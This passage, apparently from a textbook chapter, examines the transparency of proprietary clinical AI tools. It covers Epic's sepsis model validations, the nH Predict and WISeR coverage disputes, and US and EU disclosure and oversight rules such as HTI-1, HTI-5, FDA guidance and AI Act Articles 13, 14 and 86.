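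Switching a tool off takes minutes, but staff then have to do its work. After years of using AI to find adenomas, a hospital's endoscopists may have to work without it the next morning. Sánchez suggests testing staff without AI at regular intervals, although nobody knows how often would be enough. These tests take time, and endoscopists may miss adenomas that the software would have found. Hospitals could avoid some of that risk by testing staff on recorded procedures instead.

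## Clinical tools whose workings are trade secrets

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert, a commercial product from Epic, the health record vendor. The hospital controlled whether the alert ran, but Epic had chosen which patient data the model used and how to define sepsis, and it published little about either choice. This is proprietary opacity, which Burrell traced to concealment by the owner.

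### What vendors withhold

A vendor can disclose some facts about a tool and withhold others. Each omission stops people from doing something different.

| Withheld | What people can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Code and weights | Repeat the calculation or find a programming fault in it |
| Input variables | Tell which entry in the record to check, or whether an alert repeats evidence the doctor has already counted |
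| Target (the outcome the model learned to predict) | Tell whether "high risk" refers to an illness, a billing code or a cost |
| Training data | Judge whether the model learned from patients like the hospital's own |
| Validation results | Estimate before buying how many alerts will be false |
| Threshold | Decide how many missed cases to accept in return for fewer false alarms |

A hospital can usually manage without a tool's code and weights. A nurse responding to an alert would find a list of the tool's inputs much more useful. A vendor could describe those inputs and the target the tool was trained to predict on one page.

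Trade secrecy is the main legal means of withholding these facts. In the United States and the European Union, information is a trade secret if it has commercial value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law generally doesn't stop people from working out the secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, and with some models this is easy. A logistic regression with 20 inputs has 21 unknown numbers, the 20 weights and a baseline. Someone who could enter 21 suitably chosen imaginary patients and see the exact probabilities could calculate all 21 numbers. Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models from commercial online services this way in 2016.

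Vendors use contract terms to protect their trade secrets. A licence may forbid customers to reverse-engineer the software, show its documentation to outsiders or publish test results. A 2020 US rule restricted terms that stop users of certified health record software from discussing its problems.

Vendors can also restrict access to the tool itself. If a model runs on the vendor's servers and returns only "high" or "low", the hospital can't test other thresholds because it doesn't have the underlying scores.

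### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The company built the model, a logistic regression, from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although 2 Minute Medicine notes that nobody had validated it independently.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan. The study counted an alert if the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, before sepsis began. The table is calculated from the paper's figures.

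| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's area under the curve was 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

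Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and the codes don't record when the illness began. A test based on them can therefore count a high score as a correct prediction even if it came after doctors had started treatment. The Michigan team used clinical criteria, which gave each case a starting time.

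Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the study's approach hypothetical and said the researchers hadn't allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic said the threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors would need a higher one. It also said its customers' administrators could see the model's formula and inputs.

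The choice of threshold doesn't explain the model's poor performance, because the area under the curve covers every possible threshold, and a higher one would have made the model miss even more than two-thirds of the sepsis cases. The point about tuning is stronger if it means refitting the model to local patients. Epic's reply suggests that the formula was secret from patients, the public and most doctors, but not from the hospitals' technical staff. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, so giving customers the formula evidently didn't ensure that anyone examined it.

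One of the inputs was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. An antibiotic order, like the blood culture orders in the earlier example, reflects a doctor's existing suspicion, so including it made the model look better than it was. In 2024, when Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the model's accuracy fell to about chance.

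Even a weak model can help if staff use it well. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, emergency doctors and pharmacists received alerts from the original model for some patients. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial covered about 600 patients in one emergency department, so it is weak evidence about wards where nobody is assigned to respond to alerts.

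### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of a regression, and a hospital can refit it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had refitted it. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

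| | Area under the curve | Threshold (out of 100) | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version is a real improvement on the original, which had an area under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, with 7% to 14% of its alerts correct. The new version also did nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The original had failed on those early predictions. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones this time. However, Wong and colleagues could cite only a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees for Epic's figures, and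 readers cannot check that source.

The last column of the table affects how to read the 60% figure. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. If we include them, the alert caught between 42% and 54% of sepsis cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that they didn't need an alert.

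No single threshold would have worked at every site. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Because every site had refitted the model, the study can't show how well it works at a hospital that uses it without refitting. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

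Results also depend on what researchers count as a prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays. Using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, the area under the curve was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were right. When every score was counted separately, the figures fell to 0.62 and 4%. The higher figures are relevant to a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list for their whole stay, and the lower ones to a nurse deciding whether to act on a particular alert. A vendor that publishes only one area under the curve can choose the higher one, and a buyer who doesn't know how it was calculated can't tell.

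### An algorithm whose target researchers could see

The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues found to underestimate Black patients' needs was also a commercial product. They got data on nearly 50,000 primary care patients from a large hospital that used it. For each patient, they had the algorithm's inputs, its score, and the patient's later health and costs. They also knew that the algorithm was built to predict the cost of care.

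At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for extra help, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black and white patients with the same score had almost the same costs, so the algorithm was predicting cost accurately for both groups. The fault was in using cost as the target, and a vendor that validated the algorithm against that target would have found nothing wrong.

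Knowing this, the researchers could train versions with other targets. When a model predicted the number of active chronic illnesses instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14% to 27%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

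Researchers at Michigan didn't need Epic's help to show that its model missed most cases of sepsis, because they had the model's scores and their own patients' records. But they couldn't have built a corrected version of the product. Obermeyer and colleagues got further with the algorithm they studied, mainly because they knew what it was trained to predict.

### nH Predict

Insurers use some tools with secret workings to help decide what care to pay for. A patient can't avoid the effects of such a tool by ignoring its advice, and the treating doctor may never see its output. Much of what the public knows about two of these tools has come from lawsuits.

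nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. It belongs to naviHealth, a company owned by the US insurer UnitedHealth. In November 2023, patients and their families sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors to cut off payment. An Optum spokesperson told Becker’s, which reported on the case in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is not used to make coverage decisions. Optum is UnitedHealth's health services business.

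The complaint put the tool's error rate at over 90% because patients won that share of appeals. This is a poor measure of the tool's accuracy, since very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest.

The surviving claims concern a promise in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to produce documents from its internal AI Review Board and on how it paid and assessed the staff who make recommendations about care. But it could withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines.

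The judge's reason was that the source code was irrelevant, not that it was secret. Whether a doctor or a program made a decision depends on how staff worked, which can't be learned from the code. This reasoning is sensible for a contract claim, but it means plaintiffs learn only what their legal claims require. A patient who wanted to know whether nH Predict treats stroke patients fairly would have needed a different case. The plaintiffs might still learn something about the tool's accuracy, because the order covers all documents in which UnitedHealth analysed it.

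The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate the tool, but a change in company policy at the same time could also have caused it.

Courts are also slow. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* (Hilton, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth had to hand over tens of thousands of documents. In September, nearly three years after the lawsuit began, the court extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming expert witnesses to 14 October (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Documents that one side gives the other also don't automatically become public.

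### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the US public insurance programme for older people, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there must ask for approval before certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine, or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Six private companies review the requests with the help of AI. In its *FOIA Request* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for any tests of the tools' accuracy, bias, explainability and invented output. It sued in March for records about the pilot.

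EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more in October. The records are most informative about money and delays. The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay a claim, but lose that share if the patient wins on appeal. CMS presents its quality scores as a safeguard against wrongful denials, but a low score reduces a company's pay by only 5% to 10%. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months.

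CMS had found serious problems. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters CMS sent to four of the six companies. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when its limit was three. CMS told another that its pattern of denials raised questions. A third, Innovaccer, had warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request until it was. Innovaccer's approval rate from that period can't be used to judge its AI, which wasn't yet making decisions.

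Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed. The letters also don't explain how the AI works. EFF's list of the released records includes contracts, audit rules, status reports and the applications of 66 companies, but no results from tests of the AI's accuracy or bias.

CMS responds to such concerns by pointing to human review. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes CMS's statement that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. EFF doubts that these clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software, a problem similar to the hurried radiologist's.

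According to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026), 62% of requests in Texas got initial approval, and the share rose to 84% after human review. These figures come from officials quoted by the *Washington Post*, not from the released records. They imply that reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that hadn't passed at first, or 58%, so the reviewers were clearly not just signing off on whatever the software produced. But 58% isn't necessarily the AI's error rate. If the software approves the easy cases and passes the rest to a clinician without recommending a denial, as in learning to defer, then it made no mistake in the cases the clinician went on to approve. The public doesn't know whether the software works this way.

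EFF also compares the 84% with an approval rate of over 92% in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. This comparison is weak because CMS chose treatments for WISeR that it suspected were often wasteful.

### The case for secrecy

Vendors' best argument for secrecy is that nobody will pay to develop a tool that competitors can copy immediately. Collecting records from several health systems and having experts label them is expensive. US courts have also made it difficult to patent a method of calculating a diagnosis, so trade secrecy may be the only protection a small company has. This argument is fairly strong for code, weights and training data. It is weak for validation results, because a competitor can't rebuild a sepsis model from knowing that 13% of its alerts are correct. The argument's strength is somewhere in between for a model's inputs and the outcome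 it predicts, which would give a competitor a start but leave most of the work to be done.

Another argument for secrecy is that people will game a tool once they know how it works. Nobody has much reason to game a sepsis alert, but a clinic that knew which phrases led a payment tool to approve requests could put them in every request. However, a doctor who learns that Medicare requires six weeks of physiotherapy before an injection, and then records that the patient has had it, is only following the rule. Vendors could publish the medical criteria and keep secret the details of how the software detects fraud.

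Security is a reason to be careful with a model's weights, because attackers who have them can more easily calculate small changes to a scan that alter the model's diagnosis, and may be able to extract details about patients in the training data. Privacy is a good reason not to publish patients' records, whatever the vendor's commercial interests. However, keeping the weights secret is an unreliable defence for a model that many people can use, because attackers can build a copy from its answers and test attacks on the copy. Security researchers generally prefer systems that stay safe even when the attacker knows how they work.

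These arguments support limiting who sees the code and the patient data, but none of them justifies hiding a tool's measured performance from the hospitals that use it.

### Ways to check a secret tool

Hospitals and outsiders have several ways to check a tool that its owner won't fully disclose.

| Method | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on local patients | How often the tool is right at this hospital | Why it fails, and how it will do after an update |
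| Outside audit | Differences between hospitals and groups of patients, and sometimes their cause | Whatever the auditor can't obtain or may not publish |
| Confidential disclosure | Inputs, target and code, to a few experts | All of this from patients, most doctors and other hospitals |
| Contract terms | Whatever the hospital negotiated | Whatever it didn't think to ask for |
| Open-weight models | Every calculation, and behaviour on any test | Often the training data, and usually what the weights mean |

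Local testing should come first, because a tool that performs badly on a hospital's own patients isn't worth investigating further. The hospital can record the tool's scores without showing them to staff, so that alerts don't change treatment and distort the results. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study ran Epic's old model this way after switching to the new one.

The difficulty is the number of patients. Suppose a hospital wants to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points either way. With the usual 95% confidence, it needs

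1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369 patients with sepsis.

If 5% of admissions involve sepsis, measuring the sensitivity this precisely takes about 7,400 admissions. A small hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would need two and a half years, and far longer to reach the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients. Small hospitals therefore have to pool their results. They can do this without exchanging records. In the study by Wong and colleagues, each site analysed its own patients and shared only the results.

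A well-designed test can partly replace disclosure. Kamran and colleagues' method would have exposed the effect of the antibiotic orders even if nobody had known that the model used them. But researchers have to suspect a problem before they can design a test for it, and a list of the model's inputs makes problems much easier to suspect.

An outside auditor can compare many hospitals and has less reason than the vendor or the buyer to want a good result. Obermeyer and colleagues' work was in effect an audit, and it depended on a customer willing to share its data. If auditors need the vendor's permission, the vendor can choose the auditor or delay an unfavourable report.

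Confidential disclosure meets most of the vendors' objections. An expert who signs a confidentiality agreement can read the list of inputs and notice, for example, that it includes antibiotic orders, without helping a competitor. But the expert can't warn other hospitals, so each has to repeat the review or rely on a regulator to do it for all of them. Confidential disclosure also does little for a patient who wants to contest a decision, unless the expert can tell the patient which facts about them the tool used.

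A hospital has the most power over a vendor before it signs the contract. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) advises hospitals to require vendors to supply the 31 "source attributes", the facts about a predictive tool that US certification rules listed, and to supply them again with every update. Hospitals could also ask for the raw scores, notice of any change to the model and the right to publish their own test results. Large academic hospitals may get such terms. A small hospital that keeps all its records in one vendor's software can hardly threaten to leave over a sepsis alert, so it might do better to negotiate jointly with other hospitals.

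Open-weight models remove the vendor's control over testing, because anyone can download one and test it on any patient data they have permission to use. A hospital can also keep the same version for years, so the model doesn't change after it has been tested. But developers often don't publish the training data, so researchers can't rule out that it included the questions in a public test. The hospital also has to do work that a vendor would otherwise do, such as fixing security faults and deciding when the model is too old to use.

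## What the law requires vendors to disclose and clinicians to control

Since the start of 2025, US regulations have guaranteed hospitals the facts about predictive tools that they might otherwise negotiate for, but this guarantee ends on 28 December 2026. The European Union has passed a law with similar guarantees that also gives staff the right to override the tools, but it has postponed the date by which most clinical tools must comply.

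### The 31 source attributes

In January 2024, the US health technology office, ONC, published a rule called HTI-1 that changed the standards for certifying health record software (ONC, 2024). Certification is voluntary, but most vendors seek it because hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programmes. MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

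Under HTI-1, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool with its certified software had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. The entries below are invented examples of some of these attributes for a sepsis alert.

| Source attribute | Possible entry | What a hospital could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Paid for by the vendor | Look for conflicts of interest |
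| Output | Chance of sepsis in the next six hours, from 0 to 100 | Check that staff read the score correctly |
| Use outside the tool's scope | Children; patients recovering from heart surgery | Switch the alert off on those wards |
| Inputs | Age, heart rate, lactate, antibiotic orders | Notice that one input reflects a doctor's existing suspicion |
| Training data | 400,000 visits to three city hospitals | Compare those patients with its own |
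| External validation | Area under the curve of 0.76 at two other hospitals | Compare the tool with a rival |
| Monitoring | Vendor checks accuracy once a year | Decide how often to run its own checks |

Vendors had to meet these requirements by the end of 2024. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they had to give users access to a plain-language description, either on the screen or through a link. Some attributes recorded whether the tool used data on demographics or social circumstances, such as housing. Certain users could also edit the attributes, so a hospital could add the results of its own tests.

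The rule also required vendors to analyse and reduce risks to these tools' validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, to have a policy for how they obtained and used data, and to publish a summary of what they did.

HTI-1 didn't require vendors to disclose code or weights, and it set no minimum accuracy. A vendor with no information about external validation had to tell users so, but it didn't have to run a test. According to Hooper Lundy, a US law firm, the rule also didn't cover tools that a vendor's customers developed or installed themselves outside the certified product. Many hospitals have built such tools.

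### Why the government withdrew the rule

In October 2026, ONC finalised a further rule, HTI-5, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The revised criterion for decision support no longer includes the source attributes or the duty to manage risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

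The government explained its reasons most fully in the proposed rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). Vendors had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. The office also said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, or that the existing rule had led any hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test an algorithm on local data. In 2024, it had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis detection alone, but it now said the expected benefits weren't appearing.

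Nurses may well not read about training data while a patient is deteriorating. The lack of evidence about anyone else is less informative, because users had had access to the attributes for less than a year when the office published its proposal, and a hospital committee that rejects a tool after reading its documentation has little reason to announce it. Vendors could have counted how often people opened the pages in the vendors' own software, but the proposal doesn't cite any such count.

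Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments on the source attributes opposed removing them. California's attorney general and medical informaticians, who specialise in health information systems, were among those who objected to the proposal. Some commenters argued that the attributes' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. This is the strongest objection, because those teams decide whether a tool is used at all and have time to read the attributes. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide written for such teams, describes HTI-1 as the federal regulation that AI governance programmes at academic medical centres encounter most often in clinical work. That shows the teams were dealing with the rule, though it doesn't show how often the attributes changed a decision.

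Cost was another reason. Pennic puts the savings from HTI-5 at $108.1 million a year, continuing indefinitely. At the government's 7% discount rate, those savings are worth about $1.5 billion today ($108.1 million / 0.07). But both figures cover the whole rule, including the 14 deleted criteria, most of which have nothing to do with AI, so they don't show whether the source attributes cost more than they were worth.

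Vendors of certified software also complained about having to meet strict requirements that other technology companies selling similar tools did not. The complaint is fair, but it is as much a reason to extend the requirements as to drop them. ASTP/ONC replied that it lacked the legal authority to treat similar products alike. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record vendors, welcomed several changes in HTI-5 while still studying the final text.

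ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that lighter certification will leave developers more time for their customers and bring more competitors into the market. More competition could help hospitals, but a buyer could choose between two sepsis alerts more easily with validation results for both.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the office's last reason was that the safety of algorithms is already a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. The FDA regulates medical devices, but Congress has excluded much decision support from the legal definition of a device.

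### When a clinician can check the reasoning

Congress wrote this exclusion into the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision support is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
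3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition lets a vendor sell a tool without FDA review only if users can check the tool's reasoning. Otherwise, the vendor has to treat the tool as a device, and for many devices that means submitting evidence to the FDA before selling them.

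The law doesn't define "basis", so vendors look to the FDA's guidance, which isn't binding but indicates when the agency is likely to act. The FDA issued the current version in January 2026, replacing one from 2022. It recommends that vendors meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language the tool's purpose and intended patients, the inputs it needs, how its logic works, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. The tool should also point out relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing data. Much of this information was also in the source attributes, so vendors that want to avoid device regulation still have a reason to provide it after HTI-5.

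The 2026 version relaxes the policy on tools that give a single answer. The FDA previously held that the third condition required a choice of options. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against a tool that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. The agency is still wary of software for urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time to review anything. In 2022, it listed software that raises a sepsis alarm as an example of a device.

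The table applies the test to the ten-line sepsis score from earlier, in its published and secret forms, and to a language model.

| Tool | Can a professional review the basis? | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Published score, used to plan check-ups after discharge | Yes, by adding up the points | Not a device |
| Published score, used as an urgent alarm | Yes, but perhaps not in time | Device |
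| Secret score | Only if the vendor explains its inputs, logic and testing | Device, unless the vendor explains enough |
| Language model that answers from cited guidelines | The medical grounds, but not the calculation | Unclear |

A readable formula isn't enough, as the two uses of the published score show. The nurse can follow the arithmetic equally well in both, but has little time to question an alarm that requires action within minutes.

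The vendor of the secret score might meet the guidance without publishing the ten lines, because the guidance asks for a summary of the logic. The vendor could list the inputs, explain that high lactate counts most and report the test results. A doctor could then judge whether an alert made sense for a patient but could not recalculate the score. A vendor that refuses to give this summary can still sell the tool if the FDA authorises it. In 2024, the agency authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool that estimates the risk of sepsis from blood tests and other data. FDA reviewers can see confidential evidence that the public gets only in summary.

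Whether a language model can meet this requirement depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for a recommendation, a model that quotes the relevant guideline could meet it, because the doctor can read the guideline and decide. No large neural network could meet it if "basis" means the calculation. The FDA's list seems to fall between the two, since it includes a description of the logic and the data as well as the evidence. The first reading is more useful to patients, but only if the quotation supports the advice, which it often didn't in the tests described earlier. Under either reading, a model's own account of its reasoning would be a poor reason to exempt it, because the account may not match how the model produced its answer.

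Under this test, vendors of opaque tools have to prove to a regulator that their products work, while vendors of readable ones can leave the checking to doctors. Relying on doctors to catch errors in tools they can follow is risky, given the evidence that oversight often fails. A readable score can also be badly out of date or developed on the wrong patients, and a doctor can't discover that by calculating it.

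Practice has also differed from the guidance. Epic's original sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves the non-discrimination rule as the only federal minimum for them. The government's overlap argument is therefore weak for exactly the products that HTI-1 covered.

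### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 regulation applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI as well as simpler aids such as flowcharts and formulas.

Since May 2025, this regulation has placed a continuing duty on hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A hospital whose sepsis score adds a point for age over 65 would have to identify the score and consider whether the point is medically justified. The regulation doesn't ban such inputs outright, and this one is probably justified because older people are more likely to die of sepsis.

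The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied didn't use race, so looking for sensitive inputs wouldn't have exposed its bias. The general ban on discrimination still applies to a tool like this.

What counts as a reasonable effort depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, and on what the vendor has told it. HTI-5 makes the duty harder to carry out. From 28 December, the certification programme will no longer require vendors of certified software to give hospitals the source attributes, which show whether a tool uses race, sex or age and how its developer tried to make it fair. Hospitals will still have to find this out. If a hospital's contract doesn't cover it, the hospital will have to ask, and if the vendor refuses, a written record of the request would at least help to show that the hospital tried.

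### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A clinical tool can become high-risk in two ways.

The first is through the law on medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to check it before sale. Under EU device rules, most software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs this check. A sepsis alert or a program that reads X-rays would normally need it, but software that only books appointments would not. The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for tools whose reasoning a doctor can review, so the published ten-line score and the secret one would need the same kind of device assessment. It is less certain whether a score written by hand counts as AI under the Act, because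 the Act excludes systems that only follow rules people have defined.

The second way is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that set health insurance prices, and systems that triage patients in emergency care.

Article 13 covers understanding. Vendors must design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that state:

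- the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may fail;
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people, and information about its training and test data;
- where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output;
- what people need to do to oversee and maintain it, and how to collect and read its logs.

These instructions overlap heavily with the 31 source attributes, but a vendor must provide the instructions to sell a product, whether or not it is part of a health record. A neural network with thorough instructions could comply with Article 13, which doesn't ban black boxes or require vendors to publish code. But the phrase "where applicable" leaves plenty of room for argument about how much a vendor must explain.

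Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

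This includes several of the powers described earlier, but barely addresses whether people have time to use them, which the hurried radiologist did not. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could reasonably read "support" to include enough time. The trial with AI-trained doctors suggested that awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard.

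The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The EU has since postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which negotiators agreed in May 2026. A sepsis alert sold as a device therefore doesn't have to meet Articles 13 and 14 until August 2028. Tools already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until the vendor significantly changes the design, so some hospitals could be using exempt products for years.

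Articles 13 and 14 might never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to device law that would move medical devices into a different part of the AI Act, where the two articles would affect them only through later rules written for devices. Supporters want to spare manufacturers overlapping requirements. Hospitals would still get instructions covering a product's purpose, performance and remaining risks, because existing device law already requires them. But device law has no general counterpart to Article 14's detailed list of what overseers must be able to do.

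### A patient's right to an explanation

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights is entitled to a clear explanation, from the organisation that made it, of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.

The right in Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient could invoke it if an AI system placed them low in an emergency department's queue, but not if their doctor relied on an ordinary sepsis alert or scan reader, even though an error there might be just as dangerous. Patients probably can't rely on the right yet, because it depends on a classification of high-risk systems that has been postponed, although Article 86 itself has not.

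The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, also lets people ask an organisation that makes automated decisions about them for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right mainly covers decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects. If a doctor examines the patient and then decides on antibiotics, the decision falls outside that category.

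A token human decision may not be enough to keep a decision from counting as automated. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose staff almost always followed a triage score might be making automated decisions, even if staff signed each form. A high rate of agreement with the score wouldn't prove this on its own, so a court would need to know how the staff worked. Courts haven't settled how far the ruling applies to medicine.

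In a February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer as unable to pay reliably. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet resisted, citing trade secrecy.

The court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't meet this standard. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, might be enough.

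Publishing a neural network's weights therefore wouldn't satisfy the court. But a simple explanation must also describe what the system did. A heat map or a paragraph written by a language model could be challenged if it were merely plausible, although the court didn't say how to test whether an explanation matches what the system did.

The court ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret, and that national law can't exclude the right to an explanation whenever giving one would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

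This is a form of confidential disclosure, but it avoids one of the usual problems because the authority can pass the relevant part on to the patient. The procedure is weaker in hospitals because a hospital may not know how its vendor's tool works, whereas Dun & Bradstreet had produced the score itself. A hospital can explain the tool only if the vendor has told it enough, so it should secure that information in the contract, before a patient asks.

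### One sepsis alert in two hospitals

Suppose a sepsis alert fires for a 71-year-old recovering from surgery. The vendor supplies the alert with its health record software and keeps the formula secret. The table shows what the law entitles each person to see in the United States from 28 December 2026, and in the EU once newly sold alerts must meet Articles 13 and 14.

| | United States | European Union |
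|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Evidence of safety and performance, if the vendor submits the alert to the FDA as a device | Technical documents, which a notified body checks before sale |
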